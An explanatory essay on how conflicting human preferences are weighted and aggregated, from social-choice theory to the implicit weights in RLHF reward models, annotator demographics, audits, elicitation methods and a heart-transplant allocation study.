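Here e is a possible piece of evidence, pᵢ(e) is the probability that person i gave it in advance, and a(e) is the act the plan specifies if e turns up. The plan can specify a different act for each piece of evidence, so we can maximise each e's part of the sum separately. Once e has turned up, the best act maximises Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(e)uᵢ(a). Following the plan therefore means multiplying each person's original weight by the probability they gave to the evidence that turned up.

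If it rains, Ana's weight is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and Ben's is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The ratio of Ben's weight to Ana's is now 1, down from 3. This is below the break-even ratio of 2.5, so the town opens the library. If it stays dry, the ratio is 2.1/0.1 = 21 and the town opens the hall. When people agree about the probabilities, their weights are multiplied by the same number, so the ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

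Critch and Russell illustrate the result with two people sharing a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. One is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure that it will be green. Each expects a value of 27 from a plan that gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right, compared with 20 from splitting it. They show that no fixed pair of weights can produce this plan.

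These shifting weights have little to do with how much anyone cares. In the formula wᵢ = mᵢcᵢ, rain is not evidence about the conversion, c, or the importance, m. Ana gets the library because she predicted the weather better. The effect also accumulates. If Ana gives each of ten successive observations three times the probability that Ben gives it, the ratio of Ben's weight to Ana's falls from 3 to about 1 in 20,000, and he has practically no say left. Two firms might knowingly accept such terms in a contract, although the loser would be tempted to back out once the bet was settled. The terms are much harder to justify to a resident who never agreed to bet and who forecasts poorly because he had a poor education.

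### One set of beliefs for the town

The town could refuse to settle bets and form its own view of the weather instead. Suppose it averages the two forecasts to get a 60% chance of rain, and keeps the ratio at 3. The plan that depends on the weather is then worth 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 15 = 13.8, while drawing lots is worth 14.2. So the town prefers drawing lots, although Ana and Ben both prefer the other plan.

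This violates the Pareto condition, and choosing a different average would not solve the problem. Broome and Mongin each proved, in different versions of decision theory, that when people differ in both beliefs and preferences, a group that maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities cannot in general respect everything its members agree on.

Mongin later argued that a unanimous preference may not deserve respect when it rests on conflicting beliefs, and he called such unanimity spurious. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, uses the example of two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. At least one is wrong about his prospects, so their agreement is a weak reason to let them fight.

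Dietrich therefore applies the Pareto condition only when everyone has the same beliefs about everything. Limiting it to choices that depend on probabilities everyone agrees on would not be enough, because people can reach the same probability for incompatible reasons. Two voters may both be sure that a policy will harm the economy, one because she thinks official advisers said so and were right, and the other because he thinks the advisers denied it and were wrong.

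He also requires the group to revise its beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability, a requirement that plain averaging doesn't meet. In his version of the duel, the second man may have a better weapon. When both men learn that he doesn't, the group can either update the average it already had or average the men's updated beliefs. The duel is worth about +0.08 to the group under the first method and −0.19 under the second, so whether the group approves depends on the order of averaging and updating.

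Geometric averages solve this problem. The group multiplies the two men's probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Learning something divides each man's remaining probabilities by a constant, and the rescaling removes any constant, so it no longer matters whether the group combines the probabilities before or after the men learn it. Dietrich proves that if the group's preferences also vary continuously with its members' preferences, the only rules that meet his conditions take a weighted sum of utilities and combine beliefs geometrically. The weights may depend on what the members want, but not on what they believe.

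In the town, this rule puts the chance of rain at 66% and keeps the ratio at 3 whatever the weather, so the town opens the hall. The rule still ranks the bet on the weather below drawing lots, although both residents would rather bet. That seems acceptable for a public decision, since Ben's influence no longer depends on his forecasts. If drawing lots were the only alternative, and Ana and Ben understood the bet and agreed to it, the town would have little reason to stop them.

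### Different degrees of patience

Differences in patience cause similar trouble. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who adds up the value of work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but each day of delay halves the value of play and reduces the value of work by only a tenth. Working every day is worth 3.00, but the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.20. When tomorrow comes, however, the best plan is again to play for one day and then work, and the same happens every day after that. The person therefore plays forever, which is worth only 1.00.

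Pitis proves that the problem is general. If each person's preferences are consistent over time but people may discount the future at different rates, no combined ranking can satisfy the VNM axioms, rank two options equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, and still rank today's chosen plan highest tomorrow.

The town would face this problem if it could change the building's use every year. Let the numbers in the table again be utilities for one year, and suppose that Ana values each year 5% less than the one before, while Ben values it 10% less. Seen from today, the ratio for a use t years from now is 3 × (0.90/0.95)ᵗ. It starts at 3 and falls to 2.55 after three years and 2.42 after four. The best plan is therefore four years of the hall, then a library from the fifth year on. This order suits both of them because Ben discounts later years more than Ana does.

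To carry out this plan, the town has to remember when it began and keep reducing Ben's relative weight. Pitis's proposed remedy also makes the value of an act depend on what happened before it. Oddly, the more patient resident then ends up with nearly all the influence over the distant future, however much the other cares about it when it arrives. The town could instead apply one discount rate to everybody, which would remove the conflict by overruling at least one resident's view of how much the future matters. If it does neither and recalculates each year from a ratio of 3, it will always find that the library should open in four years, and Ana will never get it.

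## The weights that training on human feedback already applies

The town has to think about Ben's weight because it can't add up utilities without one. Companies that train chatbots on many people's judgements also combine conflicting preferences, but their usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applies weights without anyone having to enter them. These weights depend on who supplies the judgements, how many each person supplies and which responses people get to compare.

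Annotators, who are usually paid contractors, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers pool these comparisons and fit a reward model, which gives every response y a score, r(y). The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ at

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to choose either. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by 5 has a 99.3% chance. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its original behaviour. Each response to a prompt gets a single score, so the method treats disagreement between annotators as noise in the judgement of one typical person. Gölz,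 Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user".

### Ranking by Borda score

With unlimited comparisons, and with each response free to take any score, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Raising r(y) improves the fit as long as the model predicts fewer wins for y than annotators gave it, and worsens the fit once the model predicts more. At the best fit the two must match:

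Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here z is the random alternative. The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and increases with r(y). One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each alternative. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the higher reward although most annotators prefer A. Borda scores favour responses that few people object to, and a classic complaint is that they reward blandness. Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting. This looks like data cleaning, but it changes the voting rule, and A then comes first because it wins both of its contests.

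Suppose the town asks a chatbot what to do with its building, and there are four possible responses, each recommending one of the four uses. Ana and Ben are the only annotators. Each picks the response they prefer, or tosses a coin when indifferent. If each supplies half of the labels, the library's Borda score is 67% and the music hall's is 58%. The hall overtakes the library once Ben supplies more than 4/7 of the labels, which is a third more labels than Ana does. This threshold depends only on how Ana and Ben rank the options, so it is unrelated to the break-even ratio of 2.5 and would be the same if Ben cared a thousand times as much.

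The result also depends on which alternatives are in the sample. If Ben supplies 60% of the labels, the hall leads the library by 66.7% to 63.3%. Adding a reworded version of the response that recommends the archive puts the library ahead by 67.5% to 65%, because the library does better against the archive than the hall does, and that advantage now counts twice. Chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so developers can easily change the ranking this way without noticing.

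### Drawing an annotator for each query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make the weights easier to see. They assume that each person's utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a response's numerical features, and that the chatbot receives the same mix of queries in use as in training. Under these assumptions, pooled training has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as picking a random annotator for each query, from those who label it, and following that annotator's choice.

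A single reward function usually can't match the votes on every query, but at the best fit its errors average to zero along each feature. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, so the errors also cancel in each person's expected utility.

If annotators always choose what they prefer, and each annotator's share of the labels is the same on every query, the random draw makes each of them dictator with a probability equal to that share. When Ana supplies three-quarters of the labels, she and Ben fare as they would if she decided three queries in four, though she may have supplied more labels only because she had more free time. One advantage over the range and variance rules is that annotators can't gain by lying, because a false label changes the outcome only when the draw picks the liar, and then makes it worse for the liar.

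A group's share of the labels can also differ by subject. If only lawyers label legal questions, they have all the weight on those questions, even if they supply 2% of the labels overall.

The equivalence holds for a chatbot whose answers vary as much as the annotators' choices did. Suppose 60% of labels favour y over y′. The fitted scores then differ by 0.41, and a chatbot that chooses between the two answers according to those scores picks y 60% of the time. If further training multiplies score differences by ten, the chatbot picks y 98% of the time, and the minority preference for y′ loses nearly all its influence.

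### How strength gets lost

Suppose that we can compare people's utilities and that 60% of annotators prefer y to y′ by 1 unit, while 40% prefer y′ to y by 5. If they all vote for the option they prefer, y wins. But choosing y instead of y′ changes average utility by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. If we swap the strengths, the majority's preference is worth 5 units and the minority's 1, and choosing y raises average utility by 2.6. The votes are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only votes can pick the option with higher average utility in both.

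Real annotators are less consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information about how strong their preferences are, since people who barely prefer y will sometimes pick y′. If each annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, y gets 44% of the votes in the first case and 70% in the second, so the better response wins both times. However, as a preference gets stronger, the probability of choosing the preferred response levels off near 100%. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the majority prefers y by 1 and the minority prefers y′ by 5, y gets 51.4% of the votes, and choosing it loses 0.8 units on average. If the minority prefers y′ by 50, y still gets 51.2%, and the average loss is 14.3 units.

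A population in which everybody prefers y by 0.055 would also give it 51.4%. Nobody could tell this population from the one that loses 0.8, even with unlimited votes. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs exist unless the chance of choosing y rises in a straight line with the strength of the preference, in which case the average vote would reveal the average strength. With any other curve, vote shares don't always identify the response with the higher total utility, even when there are only two responses.

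Aouad and colleagues also derive the fit's weights for the case where utilities are linear and the differences between paired responses are normally distributed. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is their chance of picking the first response in a pair. If one annotator's p is 73% on a pair and another's is 99.3%, p(1 − p) is about 30 times as large for the first annotator.

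Their formula implies that the influence of very decisive people levels off, because the weight on their preferences falls in proportion as the strength of those preferences rises. They conclude instead that the people who care most have no influence in the limit. The fit in effect divides each decisive person's utilities by the standard deviation of their utility differences across the pairs. This is the variance rule again, and nobody has argued for applying it here.

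### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's distortion. This is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility the chatbot could achieve to the average utility the method achieves from people's comparisons. They scale utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β expresses how decisively people choose. Someone with utility 1 for one response and 0 for another picks the first 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 5. When people choose more decisively, their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response to another, so distortion grows with β.

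If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. To see why, let β be 5. Suppose a fifth of people have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others, while everybody else has utility 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority nearly always picks the special response, and the majority leans only slightly against it, so every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08, but the data look like coin tosses and don't show which response is special.

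RLHF can do worse than this minimum, which a method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves. If there is no limit on how far training can move the chatbot, RLHF's distortion eventually grows at least twice as fast as the minimum, though it never exceeds the minimum's square. Developers normally set a limit, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, a, b and c. Let β be 10. Nearly everyone has utility 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b, but one person in a thousand likes only b, with utility 1. Almost all the comparisons involve c, so the scores of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Both rarely do, but b wins slightly more often because of the few people who like it, so it gets the higher score. If the chatbot almost never produced c before this training, and the training can't change it much, it learns to produce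 b. Average utility is then about a hundredth of what a would have given.

These cases are deliberately extreme, so we can't infer from them how much utility ordinary chatbots lose. But the last one shows that choosing which pairs to label can matter as much as choosing the annotators.

### Overruling everybody

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has labelled, so developers can't let each score vary freely and instead use a function whose parameters apply to all responses. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that such a function, when linear, can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, which unrestricted Borda scores never do. Later work extends the result to richer functions.

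A small example shows how it happens. Suppose responses differ only in humour and accuracy. Everyone gains 1 unit of utility per point of accuracy, while 60% of annotators gain 10 per point of humour and 40% lose 10. They compare three pairs equally often:

| First response compared with second | Votes for the first |
|---|---|
| 10 points funnier, equally accurate | 60% |
| 1 point funnier, 5 points less accurate | 60% |
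| Equally funny, 0.1 points more accurate | 100% |

To match a 60% vote, the winning response must score about 0.41 higher than the other. The first pair therefore sets the reward for humour at about 0.04 per point. In the second pair, the winner's 1 extra point of humour accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.41, so the fit attributes the rest to its lower accuracy, which makes the reward for accuracy negative. The third pair raises the reward for accuracy, but only slightly, because its responses are so similar. Fitting all three pairs together gives accuracy a reward of −0.065 per point. The reward model then scores the less accurate response in the third pair higher, even though every annotator voted for the other one.

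### Who the annotators are

OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It chose them partly by how often their labels agreed with its researchers' own, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The work has since become more specialised. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes AI companies recruiting doctors, litigators and screenwriters, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* gives the acceptance rate at Mercor, one of the main recruiters, as 1–2%.

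These workers differ from the general public in education, age and location. In a survey of US annotators for Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the US workforce, and 65% were under 44, compared with 57% of the workforce. The hiring company Deel counted more than 70,000 AI trainers worldwide in 2025. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports that 58% of them were in the United States and 7.2% in India, which has about four times the population of the United States.

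Much of this work consists of checking law, medicine or code, where expertise matters more than being typical. For other questions, who should annotate depends on the role annotators are meant to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence, or decide questions on their own authority. Screening for agreement with the researchers makes sense if annotators stand in for the designers, but if they are supposed to represent the public, it skews the sample toward the researchers' views.

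Demographic figures are only indirect evidence of what annotators prefer. We can more directly compare the public's preferences with what chatbots produce. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts. Some responses reflected traditional values and others secular ones, or some emphasised security and others self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

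Annotators may not be the cause, since models also learn from the text they first train on. But the finding matters for the weights because annotators usually compare responses that such models generate. On average, a set of four sampled answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time. If none of the answers to a question about grief is religious, an annotator who would prefer a religious one can't choose it, and even a perfectly representative pool of annotators would give that preference no weight.

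We also cannot predict a reward model's leanings from who was paid to give the feedback. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models questions from US opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which we would not expect if graduates gave the feedback. One possible explanation is that a reward model that scores the possible answers almost equally will resemble whichever groups are most divided. When the groups were ranked by how closely they matched each model, the rankings tended to be similar, with an average correlation of 0.67, so using several of the models together would not cancel out their biases.

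### Signs of an unintended weighting

An auditor needs to know what weighting the developers intended, and can then look for departures from it in the labels, the responses and the fitted scores.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Count labels by person, group and subject | A group's share is far from what the developers intended |
| Refit with each person's labels scaled to the same total | Responses change places |
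| Compare the scores with opinion surveys | The same groups match worst on one subject after another |
| Find pairs on which all annotators agreed | The reward model reverses some of them |
| Add paraphrases of existing responses | The scores of unrelated responses move |
| Read the responses that annotators compared | A common point of view never appears |

The auditor can also refit without the least consistent annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving them out reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The reversed verdicts therefore depended on people who may have had no settled view. But removing those people is itself a choice of weights. Their answers leaned in one direction, so dropping them shifts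 influence towards the other side.

If a system keeps learning from its users, the auditor has to check it more than once. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes a loop in which the people a system serves well use it more, supply more data and get even better service. In a simple model, a 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. The warning sign is that average satisfaction rises while some group's falls, so the auditor has to track each group separately.

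None of these checks would reveal a minority that cares far more than the majority, because the votes can be the same whether or not it does. The auditor would need other evidence of how strong the preferences are, such as how long annotators take to choose, though that time is as ambiguous for annotators as it was for Ben.

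## Designing a value-learning system with stated weights

Developers who want to choose their weights, instead of inheriting them from whoever labelled the most data, have several decisions to make, and the order matters because each choice limits the later ones. For example, if they never recorded who gave each answer, they can't protect the people their system treats worst.

| Step | What to choose | How failure shows |
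|---|---|---|
| List the people who count | Who is on the list, and how much each person matters | Some of the people affected supplied no data |
| Ask them questions | Which questions, and how many per person | Very different populations fit the answers equally well |
| Put their utilities on one scale | A measure of strength, or a rule of equal influence | The decision changes when the scale does |
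| Combine the utilities | A weighted sum, floors or a lottery | A few people lose heavily while the average looks good |
| Check the incentives | How far to rely on honesty | Answers change once people learn how the system uses them |
| Deploy the system and keep asking | When to stop asking and act | New answers no longer affect the choice |

### Questions that reveal strength

Pooling everyone's votes hides how strongly people feel and makes the votes harder to model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that even if one type of model fits every individual, there may be no model of that type that fits the pooled votes. The simplest remedy is to ask each person more than one question and keep their answers together.

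With one vote per person, a population in which 70% prefer a response by 1 unit and 30% prefer the alternative by 5 can produce the same vote share as one in which everybody barely prefers the response. Asking everyone the same question twice can distinguish the two populations, if people choose by the Bradley–Terry model each time. People with strong preferences nearly always repeat their answer, while people who barely care repeat it about half the time, so 72% of the first population give the same answer twice, compared with 50% of the second.

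Asking each person twice shows that the populations differ, but it doesn't fully reveal the average strength of preference. If a person picks the response with probability p, the strength of their preference is log(p/(1 − p)). Asking everyone k times reveals the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. No finite set of these averages determines the average strength exactly, though more repeats bring the estimate closer. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) tests methods that use a fixed number of repeats and one that uses a random number. People may remember their earlier answers, so the repeated questions need some disguise.

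Asking different questions can reveal more than repeating the same one. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each person's preferences as an arrow in a space of features, such as humour and accuracy. It proves that one comparison per person identifies the average arrow, which is enough to maximise total utility. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of arrows, which designers need if they also care about the worst-off. The paper gives every arrow the same length, which assumes that nobody cares more than anybody else overall, so only the directions remain to be learned. This assumption is why its results are consistent with the finding that votes can't always show which response has the higher average utility.

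Asking people to pick their favorite of three options reveals which tastes go together. Suppose a large town splits 50–50 on every pairing of a library, an archive and a music hall. If people who like the library nearly always like the archive about as much, the hall will win almost half of the three-way choices, because the other two share their supporters. If the three tastes are equally variable and unrelated, each building will win a third. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across the population. They prove that best-of-three choices can identify how the utilities correlate, which pairwise votes can't, though the overall scale remains arbitrary. The result also depends heavily on the normal distribution, since multiplying one person's utilities by ten wouldn't change their choices.

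Developers can also record how long people take. On a standard account of quick decisions, the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Stronger preferences make the evidence build faster. If we score each choice of the first option as +1 and each choice of the second as −1, then

average score / average time = strength / threshold

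*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a population's average preference from choices and response times, even when the annotators are anonymous. The method can estimate the threshold from the same data, but it assumes that everyone shares it. Standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet include response times, although recording them would take little effort.

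| Data from each person | What it identifies | What makes people comparable |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | The average preference | Everyone's preferences have the same overall strength |
| Two different comparisons | The whole distribution of preferences | The same assumption |
| Many repeats of one comparison | The average strength, more closely with each repeat | Everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given strength |
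| Best-of-three choices | Which tastes go together | Utilities are jointly normal |
| One choice and its time | The average strength | Everyone has the same threshold |

All of these methods rely on an assumption to compare people. Ben would look lukewarm if he were careless and passionate if he were hasty. I think developers should publish this assumption along with the weights, because changing it can have the same effect as changing a weight.

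### Guaranteeing each person a minimum

A system needs no weights if each response affects only the person who asked for it, since it can then give each person what they prefer. (Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may still be better where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.) Weights matter when one choice affects several people, as with the town's building.

Suppose the town gives Ana and Ben equal weights on the original scales and may draw lots, but promises Ben an expected utility of at least 2. If the town picks the library with probability p and the hall otherwise, Ben expects 5 − 4p, so p can be at most 0.75. The expected total, 5 + 6p, rises with p, so the town chooses p = 0.75. Ana then expects 7.5 and Ben 2, for a total of 9.5, compared with 11 if the library were certain.

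This floor acts like raising Ben's weight from 1 to the break-even value of 2.5, because a town that maximises a weighted sum will draw lots between the library and the hall only if they tie. Each further unit promised to Ben lowers the total by 1.5, which equals the extra weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, adding floors to a weighted sum is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below theirs. At a weight of 2.5, every lottery between the two buildings is equally good, so the odds are set by the floor rather than the weight, at p = 0.75.

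Setting a floor can require less information than setting a weight. Ben values an expected 2 units as much as a 40% chance of the hall and a 60% chance of the archive, so the town can promise him that floor without comparing him with Ana. The result is also the same for every ratio below 2.5. If the town promises Ana 5 units as well, the library's probability must be between 0.5 and 0.75, and the unknown ratio determines only which end of that range to choose. This seems to me the best use of floors, because a mistake about the weights then does limited damage.

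Somebody still has to set the floors, and one option is to promise everyone at least what they would get on average from a random choice. A random draw from all four uses gives Ana 5 units and Ben 1.75, and with those floors the library can have a probability of up to 81%. A random draw from only the library and the hall gives them 5 and 3, and then only a coin toss between the two meets both floors. The town could also set floors that no lottery can meet, such as 6 units for Ana and 3 for Ben.

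Protecting the worst-off person means raising a common floor as high as possible. On the original scales, this gives the library a probability of 36% and leaves Ana and Ben with 3.57 units each. If we triple Ben's utilities, the library's probability rises to 68%. This rule therefore requires comparing utilities between people, which setting a separate floor for each person can avoid.

### Maximal lotteries

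A designer who trusts votes more than estimates of preference strength can use a maximal lottery, which assigns each response a probability of being chosen. The probabilities are set so that if we draw one response from this lottery and one from any other, annotators are on average at least as likely to prefer the first. When one response beats each of the others in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always selects it. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the result, though adding near-copies can.

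Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot towards a maximal lottery by making it compete with versions of itself. If Ana and Ben are the only annotators, the outcome depends on who supplies more labels. Once Ben supplies more than half, the hall wins outright, even if he hardly cares. Under RLHF, he needs 4/7 of the labels.

Despite this, Nash learning has the best worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out the reasoning briefly. Let utilities run from 0 to 1, and suppose a person gets u from the lottery's response and v from a rival's. The chance that this person votes for the lottery's response, minus the chance that they vote for the rival's, is

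f(u − v), where f(d) = 2σ(βd) − 1

Here β again measures how decisively people choose. The curve f flattens as the difference grows, so a win by d adds at most (β/2)d to the margin and a loss by d subtracts at least f(1)d. These two facts give

f(u − v) ≤ (β/2)u − f(1)v

We let the rival be the lottery with the highest average utility and average both sides over everybody. The left side can't be negative, because no rival beats a maximal lottery. So the best average utility is at most (β/2)/f(1) times the average that the maximal lottery achieves. This is the smallest factor any method can guarantee.

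That guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a small group could still do very badly. In October 2026 Brodkey and colleagues extended it to groups. Training a separate chatbot for each group works only if the groups don't overlap, since a young nurse from Ohio belongs to several groups but gets one answer. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group splits the data too finely, because 20 groups allow more than a million combinations. Their method trains one policy that takes account of a user's memberships. Within every listed group, no fixed lottery beats this policy by more than a margin that shrinks as the data grow. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require more data.

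Each group then gets the same distortion guarantee as the whole population, and a group whose members share a favourite response does almost as well as possible. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-treated group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. However, the method works by giving different people different responses, so it can't settle the town's choice between a library for Ana and a hall for Ben in the same building.

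### Why choosing a person at random keeps people honest

Weighted sums are not strategy-proof, since people can gain by misreporting their preferences. With equal weights, Ben can turn his defeat into a win by tripling his reported utilities. Floors don't prevent this. If Ben claims that the library is worth no more to him than the archive, the town can keep its promise of 2 units only by cutting the library's probability from 0.75 to 0.6, which raises his true expected utility from 2 to 2.6.

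Choosing an individual at random and doing what that person wants is strategy-proof, because a lie affects the outcome only if the liar is chosen, and the liar then gets something they want less. The designers must fix everyone's chances of being chosen before the reports come in, or people could misreport to try to improve their own chances. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, every strategy-proof system in effect gives each person their favourite item from a menu of outcomes that their own report can't change. When utilities are linear in a response's features, settling each query by a separate majority vote is also strategy-proof.

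Wojtowicz and colleagues show that designers can replace the lottery for each query with a single model that gives everyone the same expected welfare, or comes as close to that as the designers like. RLHF can approximate such a model, but annotators whose honest choices are noisy can gain by exaggerating. Someone who would honestly pick a response 73% of the time can give it more support by picking it every time.

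Ensuring honesty can sacrifice a great deal of welfare. Suppose 100 residents each have a different favourite use for the building, worth 1 to them and nothing to anybody else, and that a community centre would be worth 0.99 to everyone. Choosing a resident at random and adopting their favourite use yields a total of 1, while the community centre yields 99. Welfare can also be lost when a small minority has very strong preferences, because the draw will probably pick someone from the majority who hardly cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of attainable welfare lost can come arbitrarily close to 100%, however the designers set the chances.

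Other assumptions limit the loss. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes each response by d features and scales both those features and each person's weights on them to add up to 1. Under these and some milder conditions, the distortion from choosing a person at random grows no faster than d³, however many people or responses there are. Under the best lottery rule it grows only as √d, while any rule without lotteries can do at least as badly as d². The limit on the loss depends on the scaling, which gives everyone equal influence in advance. Without it, one person with a strong enough preference would make the loss unlimited.

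### Four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare is lost in practice by choosing an individual at random, with everyone equally likely to be chosen. They measured welfare as the gain over picking one of the two options at random, and fitted utilities to each person's choices in four datasets. In the first, people chose which patient should get a kidney, and in the second, which organisation should get donated food. In the third, 2,387 annotators chose between chatbot responses. The fourth contained trolley problems, in which people choose who dies in an unavoidable accident.

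| Choices about | Welfare lost, compared with the highest total | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

A margin of 0.66 means the average choice splits people 83% to 17%. The loss is smaller where people agree more, because a randomly chosen person is then more likely to choose what most others want. None of the datasets comes close to the theoretical worst case.

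Some chatbot annotators did worse than they would have under a random choice of response when the system maximised total welfare, used RLHF or chose an individual at random. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. Most of the loss came from accommodating a small number of people with unusual preferences. Whether that justifies lowering their floors is a moral question, and these are also the people floors exist to protect.

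The percentages depend on assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so that more consistent choices indicate stronger preferences. The figure for trolley problems is especially doubtful. The fitted utilities correctly predicted only 60% of the choices that the researchers had held back, and the predictions were so overconfident that giving every option a 50% chance would have scored better. The assumption that utilities are linear matters less. Adding squared terms clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys, and in that case deciding as if utilities were linear reduced welfare by about 1%.

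### Weighing the goals of heart transplantation

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues carried out most of these steps for a real problem. Participants in earlier studies of organ allocation usually chose which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked about the results of a whole allocation system, such as how many years of life each heart adds and how many patients survive a year on the waiting list. They argue that people should say what they want the system to achieve and let a computer work out how.

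Each question showed two sets of results for six goals, and participants picked one or said it was too close to call. Every answer ruled out some ways of weighting the goals, and the program chose further questions to narrow down the rest. The 26 participants, all from academic communities, needed about 40 questions each on average, from 17 to 74. The fitted weights then correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding those they found too close to call. Language models that were also given participants' written explanations did no better.

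The researchers scaled each participant's six weights to add up to 1 and averaged them across participants.

| Goal | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
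| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short distances for donor hearts | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Scaling the weights this way is another rule for giving people equal influence. Averaging the weights can hide disagreement. For example, the weights on biologically disadvantaged patients, whose blood type or antibodies make a match harder to find, have a spread larger than their average.

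Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged utility and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, while current US policy achieved 66%. The new policy did better on every goal except distance, so it would score higher than current policy under most ways of weighing the participants. The exact weights matter more when the new policy is compared with a simple policy of giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years, which achieved 92%.

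The study's main weakness is its sample. It excluded people who gave up before finishing, and its 26 academics don't represent patients, donors' families or surgeons. The method could easily include these groups, but someone would then have to decide whether a patient's answers should count for more than a professor's.

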